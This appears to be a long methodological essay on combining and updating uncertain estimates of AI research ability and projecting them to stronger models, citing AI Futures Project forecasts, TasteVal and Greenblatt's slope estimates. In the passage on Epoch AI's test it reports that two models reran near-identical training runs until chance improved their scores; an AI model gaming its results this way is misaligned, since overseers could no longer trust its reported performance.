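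*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) used smoother curves of this kind to reanalyse a large survey of AI researchers. Each researcher had given three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of some milestone. Earlier analyses fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't match three points, and some fits were very poor. One researcher saw a 10% chance that a milestone would take more than 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 0.02%.

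The earlier analyses produced poor fits partly because they counted an error of 5 percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%, so the fitted curve could match two points at the expense of an outer one. Adamczewski recommends log loss, which penalises errors near 0 and 100% more heavily. Adamczewski would override an expert's stated percentiles only given a strong theoretical reason to expect a particular shape, such as a belief that the quantity is a sum of many small contributions.

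Replacing the gamma curves made almost no difference to the survey's combined result, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable. A bad fit matters more when an estimator has only one interval, since there are no other answers to average it with. Even a curve that matches every stated percentile is a guess beyond the highest one. Lifland's three numbers don't determine his 99th percentile, which is around the year 2380 with the two-sided curve and 2420 with the shifted lognormal.

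A symmetric belief may also need heavier tails than a normal distribution has, which Student's t distribution provides. It looks like a normal but has an extra setting, the degrees of freedom *n*, and smaller values make extreme results more likely. Its variance is *n*/(*n* − 2) when *n* is above 2, according to Unistat's *Continuous Distributions*, compared with 1 for the standard normal. It is the right curve when someone averages a few normally distributed measurements and has to estimate their spread from the same data. For example, four test runs give 3 degrees of freedom.

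For a score with an 80% interval of 1 to 3, a normal distribution puts the 99th percentile at 3.8, and a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom puts it at 4.8. The t distribution also raises the chance of a score above 5 from about 0.006% to 0.8%. This makes it a good way to allow for an occasional large mistake in either direction, such as a contaminated test. But it works badly with output multipliers, because if the belief about *s* has a t distribution, exp(*k* · *s*) has an infinite mean for any positive *k*. An estimator who needs average output should use a normal distribution or limit the range of possible scores.

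## Combining estimates and updating them

An estimator who fits a distribution to each piece of evidence often ends up with several distributions for the same score. Suppose a programming test gives a model a score of 1.0 ± 0.5, head-to-head comparisons with engineers give 1.5 ± 0.5, and an experienced engineer who has used the model guesses 3.0 ± 1.0. All three distributions are normal, and the figure after each ± is the standard deviation. One common way of combining these estimates gives 1.44 ± 0.33, and another gives 1.83 ± 1.11. The right choice depends on why the sources disagree.

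### Precision weighting

The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the square of its SD. Precision weighting averages the estimates in proportion to their precisions:

*s* = Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*, with SD = 1/√(Σ*wᵢ*) and *wᵢ* = 1/SD*ᵢ*²

The test and the comparisons each have a precision of 4, and the engineer's guess has a precision of 1. The combined score is (4 × 1.0 + 4 × 1.5 + 1 × 3.0)/9 = 1.44, and its SD is 1/√9 = 0.33. Halving an estimate's SD quadruples its weight, so the engineer's guess gets only one-ninth of the total weight.

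This calculation is correct if all the estimates concern the same score, their SDs are accurate and their errors are independent. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined estimate is more precise than any single estimate.

The combined SD doesn't depend on how much the estimates disagree. It would be 0.33 even if the engineer had guessed 5, so the estimator has to check for conflict separately. One way is to divide each estimate's distance from the combined score by that estimate's SD, square the results and add them up. The total should average 2 for three sound estimates. Here it is 3.2, and chance alone would produce a larger total about one time in five, so this much disagreement is not unusual. If the engineer had guessed 5, the total would be 13, which chance alone would exceed less than once in 600 times. The estimator should then suspect that an SD is too small or that the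 sources are measuring different things.

### Errors that the sources share

Estimates can agree closely and still all be wrong in the same direction. The test and the comparisons might both have used engineers weaker than the profession as a whole, and the experienced engineer might work with similarly weak engineers. All three scores would then be too high by a similar amount.

If the shared error has an SD of 0.7, on top of the SDs already given, its variance adds to that of the combined estimate:

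SD = √(0.33² + 0.7²) = 0.78

The score stays at 1.44, because an error that affects every source equally gives no reason to prefer one of them. Collecting more estimates of the same kind barely helps, since even a hundred would leave an SD of 0.7. Comparing the estimates with one another can't reveal the shared error, so an estimator has to judge its size from outside evidence, such as how far off similar tests have been in the past.

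Sometimes the stated SDs already include the shared error, so adding it again would count it twice. If each of the three includes a shared error of 0.4, the estimator should remove it before weighting and add it back once at the end, which gives 1.34 ± 0.45.

The survey of AI researchers that Adamczewski reanalysed has a shared error of this kind. It asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. These events are nearly the same, but the earlier analysis gave the first a 50% chance by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2110. Surveying more researchers would reduce the sampling error in each date but not the gap between them, which comes from the wording.

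### Mixtures and other averages

A mixture assumes that only one of the estimates is right. To simulate an equal-weight mixture of the three estimates, a program picks one at random in each run and draws a score from it. The mixture's mean is the average of the three centres, 1.83. The variance is the average of the three variances (0.50) plus the variance of the three centres (0.72), so the SD is √1.22, or 1.11.

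Unlike precision weighting, a mixture gets wider when the sources disagree. It suits cases where we don't know whether the engineer noticed an ability that the tests missed or was just lucky with the model. But when independent sources agree, the mixture is no narrower than the individual estimates. Mixing ten independent estimates of 1.5 ± 0.5 gives 1.5 ± 0.5 again, whereas precision weighting gives 1.5 ± 0.16.

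Two other methods lie between these. The first averages quantiles, taking the mean of the three 10th percentiles, the mean of the three medians, and so on. For normal distributions this averages both the centres and the SDs, giving 1.83 ± 0.67. It suits experts who have seen much the same evidence and differ mainly in how they read it. The second takes the geometric mean of the three densities at each point (the cube root of their product), then rescales so that the total probability is 1. This gives 1.44 ± 0.58 and treats the three sources as having only one source's worth of information between them. Multiplying the densities without taking the cube root, then rescaling, gives exactly the precision-weighted answer.

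| Method | Combined score | 80% interval | Chance of a score above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision weighting | 1.44 ± 0.33 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 1 in 650,000 |
| Precision weighting with a shared error | 1.44 ± 0.78 | 0.5 to 2.4 | 2% |
| Geometric mean of densities | 1.44 ± 0.58 | 0.7 to 2.2 | 0.4% |
| Average of quantiles | 1.83 ± 0.67 | 1.0 to 2.7 | 4% |
| Equal-weight mixture | 1.83 ± 1.11 | 0.7 to 3.5 | 17% |

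The methods differ most in the upper tail. Anyone using the first row would have to treat a score above 3 as practically impossible, even though one of the three sources gave it a 50% chance.

Researchers who pool expert forecasts face the same choice. Adamczewski sorts their methods into those that average the probabilities at a given value, as a mixture does, and those that average the values at a given probability, as quantile averaging does. Averaging probabilities barely reflects how extreme the most extreme forecaster is. If one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The geometric mean is therefore attractive if the second expert can tell 1% from 0.1%, but dangerous if that expert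 is just overconfident.

Averaging values can also mislead when beliefs are skewed, because a few very large values can dominate the mean. When researchers were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the median answer was 70 and the mean was 784,000. Anyone averaging the quantiles of a slope or an output multiplier should therefore take logarithms first.

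Adamczewski settled on the median, which gives the same answer in either direction, but reported very low confidence that this was an improvement. The median works badly when there are only a few estimates. In the example, it is the middle estimate, 1.5 ± 0.5, for any score above 0, and it would not change if the engineer's guess rose from 3 to 30.

For most human-relative scores, a sensible default is to combine test results by precision weighting with a shared error, and people's judgements as a mixture. Park and Budescu found that simple averaging reduces overconfidence, which also supports using methods that narrow the distribution less when combining experts' judgements.

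### When the new result is for a newer model

A second test of the same model gives another estimate to combine with the first. But developers release new models every few months, so the next result is often for a different AI. The estimator then has to project the old estimate forward to the new model before combining it with the new result.

Suppose the old model's score is 1.8 ± 0.5, the estimator expects its successor to gain 0.6 ± 0.3, and the successor scores 3.2 ± 0.6 on a new test.

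1. Add the expected gain to the old score, which gives 2.4.
2. Combine the two uncertainties, which gives √(0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.58.
3. Combine 2.4 ± 0.58 with 3.2 ± 0.6 by precision weighting, which gives 2.8 ± 0.42.

Someone who skipped the first two steps and combined 1.8 ± 0.5 directly with the test would get 2.4 ± 0.38. The estimator already expected the new model to be at 2.4 before the test, so a better-than-expected result would seem to have left the estimate unchanged.

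The estimator's other beliefs should change only in response to the difference between the test result and the expected score. The test came out 0.8 above the expected 2.4, and the calculation divides this difference among the possible causes in proportion to their variances. It attributes about 0.41 to error in the test, 0.29 to the old model having been better than the estimator thought, and 0.10 to a larger gain. The estimate of the old model's score therefore rises to 2.1 ± 0.40 and the estimated gain to 0.7 ± 0.28, even though nobody retested the old model.

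The estimator has to choose the expected gain before looking at the result, or they will tend to choose one that makes the result unsurprising. The old estimate and the new test may also share an error. If the same weak group of engineers supplied the human results for both, adding an error with an SD of 0.4 to each, the combined score is still 2.8 but its SD rises from 0.42 to 0.50.

Forecasters revise their estimates of the rate of progress in this way. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added three newly tested models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, to the data behind its forecasts. Progress in coding had beaten expectations, so Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AI would need to fully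 automate coding from 3 years to 1, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The second change may count the same good impression of Opus 4.6 twice. The model had already raised the estimated speed of progress, and here it also shortened the distance left to cover. Using it for both changes is legitimate if they draw on different information, such as its measured time horizon and the experience of working with it.

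### When the result is hard to believe

Suppose the new model had scored 6 on the test instead of 3.2. Precision weighting gives 4.1 ± 0.42, which is strange because it is about three SDs above what the estimator expected and about three below the test result. If the stated errors were right, a gap this large between expectation and result would occur about once in 60,000 tests, and tests are broken far more often than that.

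The estimator can allow for a broken test by assigning a probability in advance to the test being faulty. In the table below, that probability is 5%, and a faulty test's error has an SD of 3 instead of 0.6. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a fault after each result.

| Test result | Chance that the test is faulty | Score, ignoring faults | Score, allowing for faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
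| 4.5 | 21% | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 6.0 | 99% | 4.1 | 2.6 |

A result of 6 raises the estimate less than a result of 3.2 does, because the estimator hardly trusts a test that gives a result that high.

This assumes that only the test could be wrong, but the estimator's forecast of the gain could also be badly off, for instance because a new training method produced a leap. If such a leap is given a 5% chance and the same wide SD, a faulty test and a real leap are about equally likely after a result of 6. The belief then has two peaks, one near 2.5 and one near 5.9. Its mean of about 4.2 falls between them, where the true score is unlikely to be, so it is better to report both peaks than the mean. A second test of a different design would usually show which explanation is right, while rerunning the first would help only if its fault were due to chance.

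Checking a test directly for faults often takes little effort. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined their own pilot test of craft judgement, in which a model had to pick the item that human experts preferred from each pair. The preferred item came first in 95.6% of the 250 pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would have got that score. Using a clue in the file names was enough to score 91.2%. Before accepting a startling result, an estimator should find out how well a model could score with strategies that don't use the ability being tested.

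The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this very unexpected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and now all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate wouldn't surprise it. That range covers errors in the size of the speedup, but a forecaster also needs to assign some probability to a flaw in METR's method.

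### The August 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* both combines and updates estimates of when AIs will fully automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead used three methods, which extrapolate METR's time horizons, how much AIs speed up software engineers, and the leading AI company's revenue. Each of them chose weights for the methods, and their model combined the results as a mixture. They gave the most weight to the speedup method, partly because they are less uncertain about what speedup would correspond to full automation.

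Kokotajlo noticed that the three methods gave him almost the same answer, so he made his overall forecast slightly more confident than the model's. He had to add the extra confidence by hand because a mixture can't add it.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three methods run through the same model and one person chose the inputs to all of them. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results first, although Lifland saw the output of a simplified speedup model before setting his parameters. A small increase in confidence, like Kokotajlo's, seems about right. Halstead instead lowered the model's 70% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 to 60% because 70% felt too confident.

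The authors also reconsidered two of the model's parameters for research taste. The taste slope sets how fast AIs' taste improves as effective compute grows, and the top-to-median multiplier is the best researcher's taste divided by the median researcher's. Lifland raised both because of P-Zero Research's early results, which also influenced Halstead's first set of parameters. Kokotajlo changed neither, because his slope was already higher than the others' and his multiplier was close to theirs.

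| | Taste slope | Top-to-median multiplier | Growth rate of taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Lifland, after | 2.3 | 4 | 1.16 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 1.44 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 1.51 |

The last column multiplies the slope by the logarithm of the multiplier, scaled so that Lifland's old values give 1. It shows the relative rate at which the logarithm of an AI's taste rises with effective compute. Lifland's two modest changes in response to the new evidence raise his rate by 16%. That increase is less than a third of the earlier gap between him and Kokotajlo, whose rate is still much higher.

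When new evidence agrees with the median of an estimate, it can be right to leave the median unchanged. The interval around the median should still narrow, unless the evidence is too weak to matter.

### What P-Zero found

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which P-Zero published in October, tests how well a model designs experiments and learns from them when someone else has chosen the problem. It has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a small language model. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI training.

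Twenty-four experts made one attempt each, using the same coding agent but no AI help with the design. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn measured each model's compute multiplier against it. If the baseline takes 20 hours of computing to reach a result that the model's attempt reaches in 10, the multiplier is 2. When the two attempts end at different results, the comparison uses the weaker result.

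Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5 scored 1.29 at its highest reasoning setting, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.33. This result fits the early report that it was level with experts. Since December 2025, the best models' multipliers have doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before then.

Converting the 2.3 into a human-relative score requires two further assumptions. The best of three people is on average 0.85 SD above the median, so an AI that matches the baseline would score roughly 0.85 relative to the experts P-Zero recruited. If the best of 1,000 researchers has 4 times the median's taste, as Lifland and Kokotajlo assume, a factor of 2.3 adds another 1.9 SDs. Opus 5.5 would then score about 2.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 4.1 for the ends of the interval.

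Even that range is too narrow, because Jaffe and Sherburn's intervals account for the choice of tasks and for luck in the models' runs but treat the human results as fixed. With only about three people per task, one expert's good or bad week could noticeably move the baseline.

As with Anthropic's test of next steps, the trend is more reliable than the level, because errors common to all the models largely cancel. In one check, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks to make them more like ordinary research. Opus 5's multiplier fell to 49% of its usual value, and the older Opus 4.5's fell to 40%. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. If both are real, the usual version of the tasks overstates the models' level by about a factor of two but doesn't greatly change their measured rate of improvement, which is what the AI Futures Model's slope depends on.

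The size of the acceleration, however, depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results, ignoring how much computing they took. On that measure, Opus 5.5 is only 1.14 times as good as the human baseline, and the performance of the best models has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change in December 2025.

### How far to move

Jaffe and Sherburn ran the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August parameters but substituted their own trend for taste. The original parameters imply that taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while TasteVal's recent trend is a doubling every 4.6 points. This change moves the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. It also raises the chance of what they call a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%. In that scenario, better taste alone is enough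 to keep AI progress accelerating. They describe these results as naive extrapolations and assume that the unmeasured parts of taste improve as fast as the measured part.

Replacing the old value completely gives the new evidence all the weight, even though the 95% interval around 4.6 runs from 3.1 to 8.8 and so includes Kokotajlo's 8. Precision weighting on logarithms gives a value between the two. Suppose the forecaster's 80% interval around 8 extends a factor of two each way, and the difference between TasteVal's tasks and a company's research could distort the trend by another factor of two. The combined estimate is then a doubling every 6.2 points, with an 80% interval from 3.7 to 10. With the multiplier at 4, that corresponds to a taste slope of about 3.8. Ignoring the difference between the tasks and real research would give 5.1 points instead of 6.2.

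Lifland and Halstead couldn't apply this calculation to their August values, because those already reflect P-Zero's early results. To avoid counting the evidence twice, Lifland would have to start again from 2.1 and 3.7 and update once on the published figures.

The models look less capable in several other tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the paper's gains after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance improved their results, which is a reason not to let an AI report its own score.

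This conflicts with TasteVal less than it seems to. GPT-5.6 Sol had a compute multiplier of 0.59 on TasteVal, so it was behind the experts there too. Matching a successful paper is also a high bar, because researchers who tried similar things and failed didn't publish them. If one researcher in 20 could have found such a technique with the same resources, a model's failure suggests only that its score is probably below 1.64. The results for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are harder to reconcile with TasteVal. Both beat its baseline but fell short of the paper, although they had probably seen the paper in training. However, Epoch AI's task included carrying out the idea, which TasteVal leaves to a separate agent.

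The other tests mostly concern the choice of what to study. TASTE asks models to judge proposals, and the best model matched expert preferences less often than other researchers did. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature frozen in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Models score well on this measure by predicting what people will do, so a model with better ideas than the field's would lose marks for them. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

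These tests probably measure different skills, so an average of a high score for designing experiments and a low one for choosing problems would describe neither. It is better to estimate the two separately and decide how much each matters to the forecast. Suppose they contribute equally to the logarithm of research taste, and that design keeps doubling every 4.6 index points while problem choice doubles every 15.7, the rate TasteVal found for design before December 2025. Taste as a whole then doubles every 7.1 points, close to the 8 that Kokotajlo was already using.

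## Projecting the estimate to stronger models

The simplest way to project a score to a stronger model is to assume that AIs gain the same number of SDs each time their effective compute grows tenfold:

future score = present score + *b* × *N*

The slope *b* is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in effective compute, and *N* is the number of tenfold increases, or the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two models' effective compute. A hundredfold increase gives an *N* of 2, and a threefold increase gives about 0.5. If the slope is 1.2 and today's model scores 2.8, its successor would score 5.2 after a hundredfold increase and about 3.4 after a threefold increase.

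Nobody has measured the slope *b* well. In June 2025, Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay put it at about 1.2, by which he meant little more than "maybe a bit above 1". His estimate was for a company whose AIs have already taken over its research and are finding better algorithms. He also assumed that each tenfold increase would let the company run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. If the company put everything into ability instead, he would expect *b* to be 1.3 or 1.4. For the models of mid-2025, he thought *b* was probably well below 1.2.

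### Exams, contests and a virology test

Greenblatt's first source is his comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams. GPT-4 scored 0.5 SD higher on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE (a test for graduate school), 1.2 on the law school test, 1.4 on the verbal GRE and 1.9 on AP Calculus. The verbal figure may be too low because GPT-4 was close to the top mark.

The compute gap is also a guess. Outside estimates put GPT-3.5's training compute at about a tenth of GPT-4's, and OpenAI charged about a twentieth as much per token for it. Greenblatt infers that GPT-3.5 was a tenth of the size and trained for about as long. That is a slightly inefficient use of compute, so his range for the gap in effective compute runs from 10-fold to 30-fold, which gives a slope between 1 and 0.7. A forecaster could get a slope of 0.3 from the SAT alone or 1.9 from the calculus exam alone.

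His second source is OpenAI's series of reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each was about 1 SD better than the one before on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and on AIME, a mathematics contest for American school pupils. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar increase in compute from o1-preview to o1 is plausible. That gives a slope of about 1 SD per tenfold increase in compute.

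The tenfold steps cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for correct answers. One reader objected that this leaves out pretraining, the earlier and larger stage in which a model learns from text. If o3's reinforcement learning took as much compute as its pretraining, and all three models had the same pretraining, then o1 used only about 9% more total compute than o1-preview, and o3 about 80% more than o1. A gain of one SD would then imply a slope of 27 SDs per tenfold increase in total compute for the first step and nearly 4 for the second.

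Greenblatt accepts that his figure may be a mild underestimate, but argues that o1 had far less reinforcement learning than was ideal for contest problems. Most of the gain therefore came from adding more of it, he says, and scaling both stages together would have given a similar result. He thinks the figure could also be an overestimate, because the first increases in a neglected kind of training may bring unusually large gains.

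The slope of 27 is absurd enough to show that total compute is the wrong divisor here. But if the gains came from practising problems with checkable answers, a slope of 1 is evidence about skills that developers can train in that way, and weaker evidence about choosing a research direction.

A third comparison comes from a virology test that ranks models among expert virologists instead of students. GPT-4 Turbo was at the 43rd percentile in mid-2023 and o3 was at the 94th in April 2025, a gain of about 0.9 SD a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year, and Greenblatt puts it at about fifteenfold, which is 1.2 tenfold increases. The slope is therefore between 0.8 and 0.9 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute.

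Time horizons give a looser check. According to *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, models with ten times the training compute can do tasks about five times as long, which is 2.3 doublings. By one admittedly wild guess, each doubling is worth 0.7 SD among software engineers, so ten times the compute is worth 1.6 SDs. Algorithms also improved over the same period and account for some of that gain, so the slope for effective compute should be lower.

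### Go and human brains

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself, improved much faster. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt counts that as 1.9 SDs in a field of 100,000 to 1 million players. Compute grew by a factor of 40/15, or 0.43 orders of magnitude, so the slope is a little over 4 SDs per order of magnitude.

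Greenblatt settles on a slope of 2 to 4 because comparing two points in one training run is a poor substitute for comparing two finished models. Developers usually make a network's learning steps smaller during training, which improves play late in the run and makes the program seem to learn faster than it does. The final AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach both levels. Greenblatt also recalls that Go programs passed through the human range more slowly than a slope of 4 would predict. He thinks the slope might be closer to 1 without the program's search through possible moves during play.

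The highest estimates of the slope come from data on human brain size. Someone whose brain is 1 SD larger than average, or about 12% larger by volume, scores about 0.3 SD higher on IQ tests. Making a brain ten times as large takes about 20 such increases, so if training compute is proportional to brain volume, the slope is 20 × 0.3, or 6 SD per tenfold increase in compute.

Other assumptions give a lower slope. When developers have ten times the compute, they typically make the model only about three times as large and use the rest to train on more data, which halves the slope to 3. If the number of synapses grows with the square of brain volume, the slope is also 3. Greenblatt gives 5 for the case halfway between proportional and squared growth, though his inputs imply about 4. Larger brains may also be associated with higher IQ for other reasons, such as youth or fewer harmful mutations,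 which would make any of these figures too high. The figures could also be too low, because a larger AI usually gets more data, whereas a person with a larger brain doesn't get more experience to learn from.

The bigger problem is that the calculation extrapolates far beyond the human range. Brains 3 SDs above average size are only about twice as large as brains 3 SDs below, so nearly everyone falls within 0.3 orders of magnitude. A correlation measured within that range is weak evidence of what a brain ten times as large could do.

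Another argument from IQ compares how success rates rise in people and AIs. People's chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, and AIs typically go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark over about one tenfold increase in effective compute. Equating the two gives 50 points, or 3.3 SDs, per tenfold increase, with a plausible range from 25 to 100 points. But when AIs took whole IQ tests with unpublished questions, their scores rose by only 15 to 20 points, or 1 to 1.3 SDs, a year between early 2024 and mid-2026. AIs master some kinds of question earlier than others, so their total scores rise more slowly than their scores on any one kind, which may explain the difference.

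### Weighing the evidence

| Evidence | SDs per tenfold increase | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on exams | 0.7 to 1 | The compute gap is a guess and the exams disagree |
| o1-preview to o1 to o3 on contests | about 1 | Counts only reinforcement learning |
| Virology test, 2023 to 2025 | 0.8 to 0.9 | Infers compute from the calendar |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | Compares two moments in one run |
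| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | Extrapolates far beyond real brains |

Greenblatt gives most weight to language models because he expects automated research to continue their trend at first. He gives the comparison with the human brain little weight, but it still raises his estimate because he expects AIs to move towards the brain's steeper returns once they are well past human level.

That argument is reasonable for AIs far above human level but weak for next year's model. For a single step from a model within the human range, the direct evidence supports a slope slightly below 1. The lognormal belief from the running example, with a median of 1.22 and an 80% interval of 0.5 to 3, allows for this, giving a 39% chance of a slope below 1 and a 24% chance of one above 2. An estimator who put no weight on Go or brains should lower the median to about 0.9 and narrow the upper side of the distribution.

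### Gains in rank or gains in SDs

Greenblatt also describes a model that extends the trend by rank instead of by a constant gain in SDs. Each tenfold increase improves an AI's rank 20-fold, so an AI as good as the 1,000th-best engineer becomes as good as the 50th-best. Once the AI is the best on Earth, the next tenfold increase makes it as good as the best person among the populations of 20 Earths.

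The two models differ in how quickly the share of people ahead of the AI shrinks:

- Constant gain in rank: share ahead = present share / 20^*N*
- Constant gain in SDs: share ahead = 1 − Φ(*s* + 1.2*N*)

Under the first model, the share of people ahead of the AI falls by the same factor every time, while under the second the factor grows as the AI's score *s* rises, because the tail of a bell curve shrinks roughly as exp(−*s*²/2). A gain of 1.2 SDs then cuts the number of people ahead by a factor of about 4 if the AI starts at the median, 20 if it starts at about 1.5, and 300 if it starts at 4. The table shows the results of each model for an AI that starts at a score of 2.

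| Tenfold increases | Score, constant rank gain | People ahead | Score, constant SD gain | People ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1 in 44 | 2.0 | 1 in 44 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 1 in 880 | 3.2 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 1 in 18,000 | 4.4 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 1 in 7 million | 6.8 | 1 in 190 billion |
| 6 | 6.2 | 1 in 2.8 billion | 9.2 | 1 in 56 billion billion |

Greenblatt suspects that the rank model is more accurate around the level of top humans, because AIs have historically taken longer to cross that part of the scale than a constant gain in SDs would predict. But the gaps between o1-preview, o1 and o3 are evidence against this. In the running example, a model at 2.8 SDs needs 1.7 tenfold increases to match the best of 2 million engineers if it gains 1.2 SDs each time, but 2.9 if its rank improves 20-fold each time.

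He prefers SDs above the human range because progress under the rank model seems too slow there. He guesses that the Go program he expects to beat the best player from a billion Earths would be only 3 to 8 tenfold increases in effective compute beyond the first program to beat the best human. Under the rank model, reaching that level takes about 7 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase instead adds 1.2 SDs, and each Earth has a million players, 3 are enough to match the best player from about 30 billion Earths.

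For long projections, the choice between the rank model and the SD model matters more than the exact slope. Greenblatt's median forecast for the first year after full automation is 6 tenfold increases. Suppose the AI starts level with the 10th-best researcher in a field of 2 million, at a score of 4.4. It would then reach 7.4 under the rank model and 11.6 under the SD model. Lowering the SD model's slope from 1.2 to 1 would reduce this gap of 4.2 SDs by only 1.2. Greenblatt notes that other tails are possible, and nobody has data on general research ability beyond the human range that could distinguish between them.

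### Counting gaps from median to best

Greenblatt checks his figure with a method that doesn't use effective compute. He measures how long AIs took to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers, then assumes they will cover further gaps of the same size at the same rate.

1. Estimate how many years of ordinary progress the company will get in the year after full automation. Greenblatt's median is 5.
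2. Estimate how many years of ordinary progress the AIs needed to go from median to best. He supposes 2.
3. Divide, which gives 2.5 gaps.
4. Multiply by the size of the gap. Greenblatt's guesses about the company put it at 3 SDs on the wider field's scale, so the gain is 7.5.

The slope method gave 1.2 × 6, or 7.2 SDs. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he chose the 2 years as an illustration rather than measuring them. At 1.2 tenfold increases a year, crossing 3 SDs in 2 years amounts to assuming a slope of 1.25. If he had assumed 4 years, the gain would have been 3.75 SDs.

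The method could become more useful as AIs cross the range, because forecasters will be able to observe the crossing. They will have to correct for AIs speeding up research during it. In another of Greenblatt's examples, AIs reach the median employee's level at the start of 2027 and fully automate research at the start of 2028, while progress runs at three times its ordinary rate. The crossing then takes 3 years of ordinary progress, not 1, so 5 more years of ordinary progress would add about 1.7 times the gap between those two levels, or about 5 SDs. Without the correction, the estimate would be 5 times the gap, or 15 SDs.

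An AI's skills may also develop in a different order from a person's, and if they do, the gap between two employees is an odd unit for measuring its progress. The same division works for any quantity that rises smoothly through the human range, such as how much algorithmic progress a researcher makes with a fixed amount of compute.

### The AI Futures Model's taste slope

The AI Futures Model uses the same kind of slope for research taste. In the model, an AI's taste, measured in SDs, rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. As with Greenblatt's figure, the slope comes from other skills. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) bases it on how quickly AIs moved through the human range on a variety of metrics.

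In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland raised his slope from 2.1 to 2.3. The update lists the forecasters' values without a unit, so comparing them with Greenblatt's 1.2 as if both were SDs per tenfold increase would be a mistake.

In the model, each further gain in software efficiency takes more research than the last, and the slope determines whether better taste alone can make up the difference. In the median case of the December 2025 version, taste doubles about 0.25 times for each doubling of effective compute, but it would have to double about 0.32 times to keep up. So if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the speed of research would take about 20% longer than the one before. A slope about a quarter higher would be enough for a taste-only singularity, which occurs in 38% of the model's simulations.

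### Adding uncertain quantities

Both terms of the projection are uncertain, so the future score needs a distribution too. In the running example, the present score is normally distributed at 2.8 ± 0.42. The gain from one tenfold increase is lognormal, with a mean of 1.56 and an SD of 1.24.

Means always add, so the future score has a mean of 2.8 + 1.56 = 4.4. If the two errors are independent, their variances also add:

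SD = √(0.42² + 1.24²) = 1.3

Adding the two 10th percentiles and the two 90th percentiles gives an interval from 2.8 to 6.3, which is too wide because the two quantities would rarely both be that low or both be that high. A normal curve with a mean of 4.4 and an SD of 1.3 is also wrong, because most of the uncertainty comes from the gain, which is skewed.

Simulation solves both problems, and it needs no formula for the shape of the answer:

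1. Draw a present score from its distribution, using 2.8 + 0.42*z*, where *z* is a random draw from a standard normal.
2. Draw a gain with a fresh *z*, using 1.22 × exp(0.70*z*).
3. Add them and record the total.
4. Repeat 100,000 times, sort the totals and read off the percentiles.

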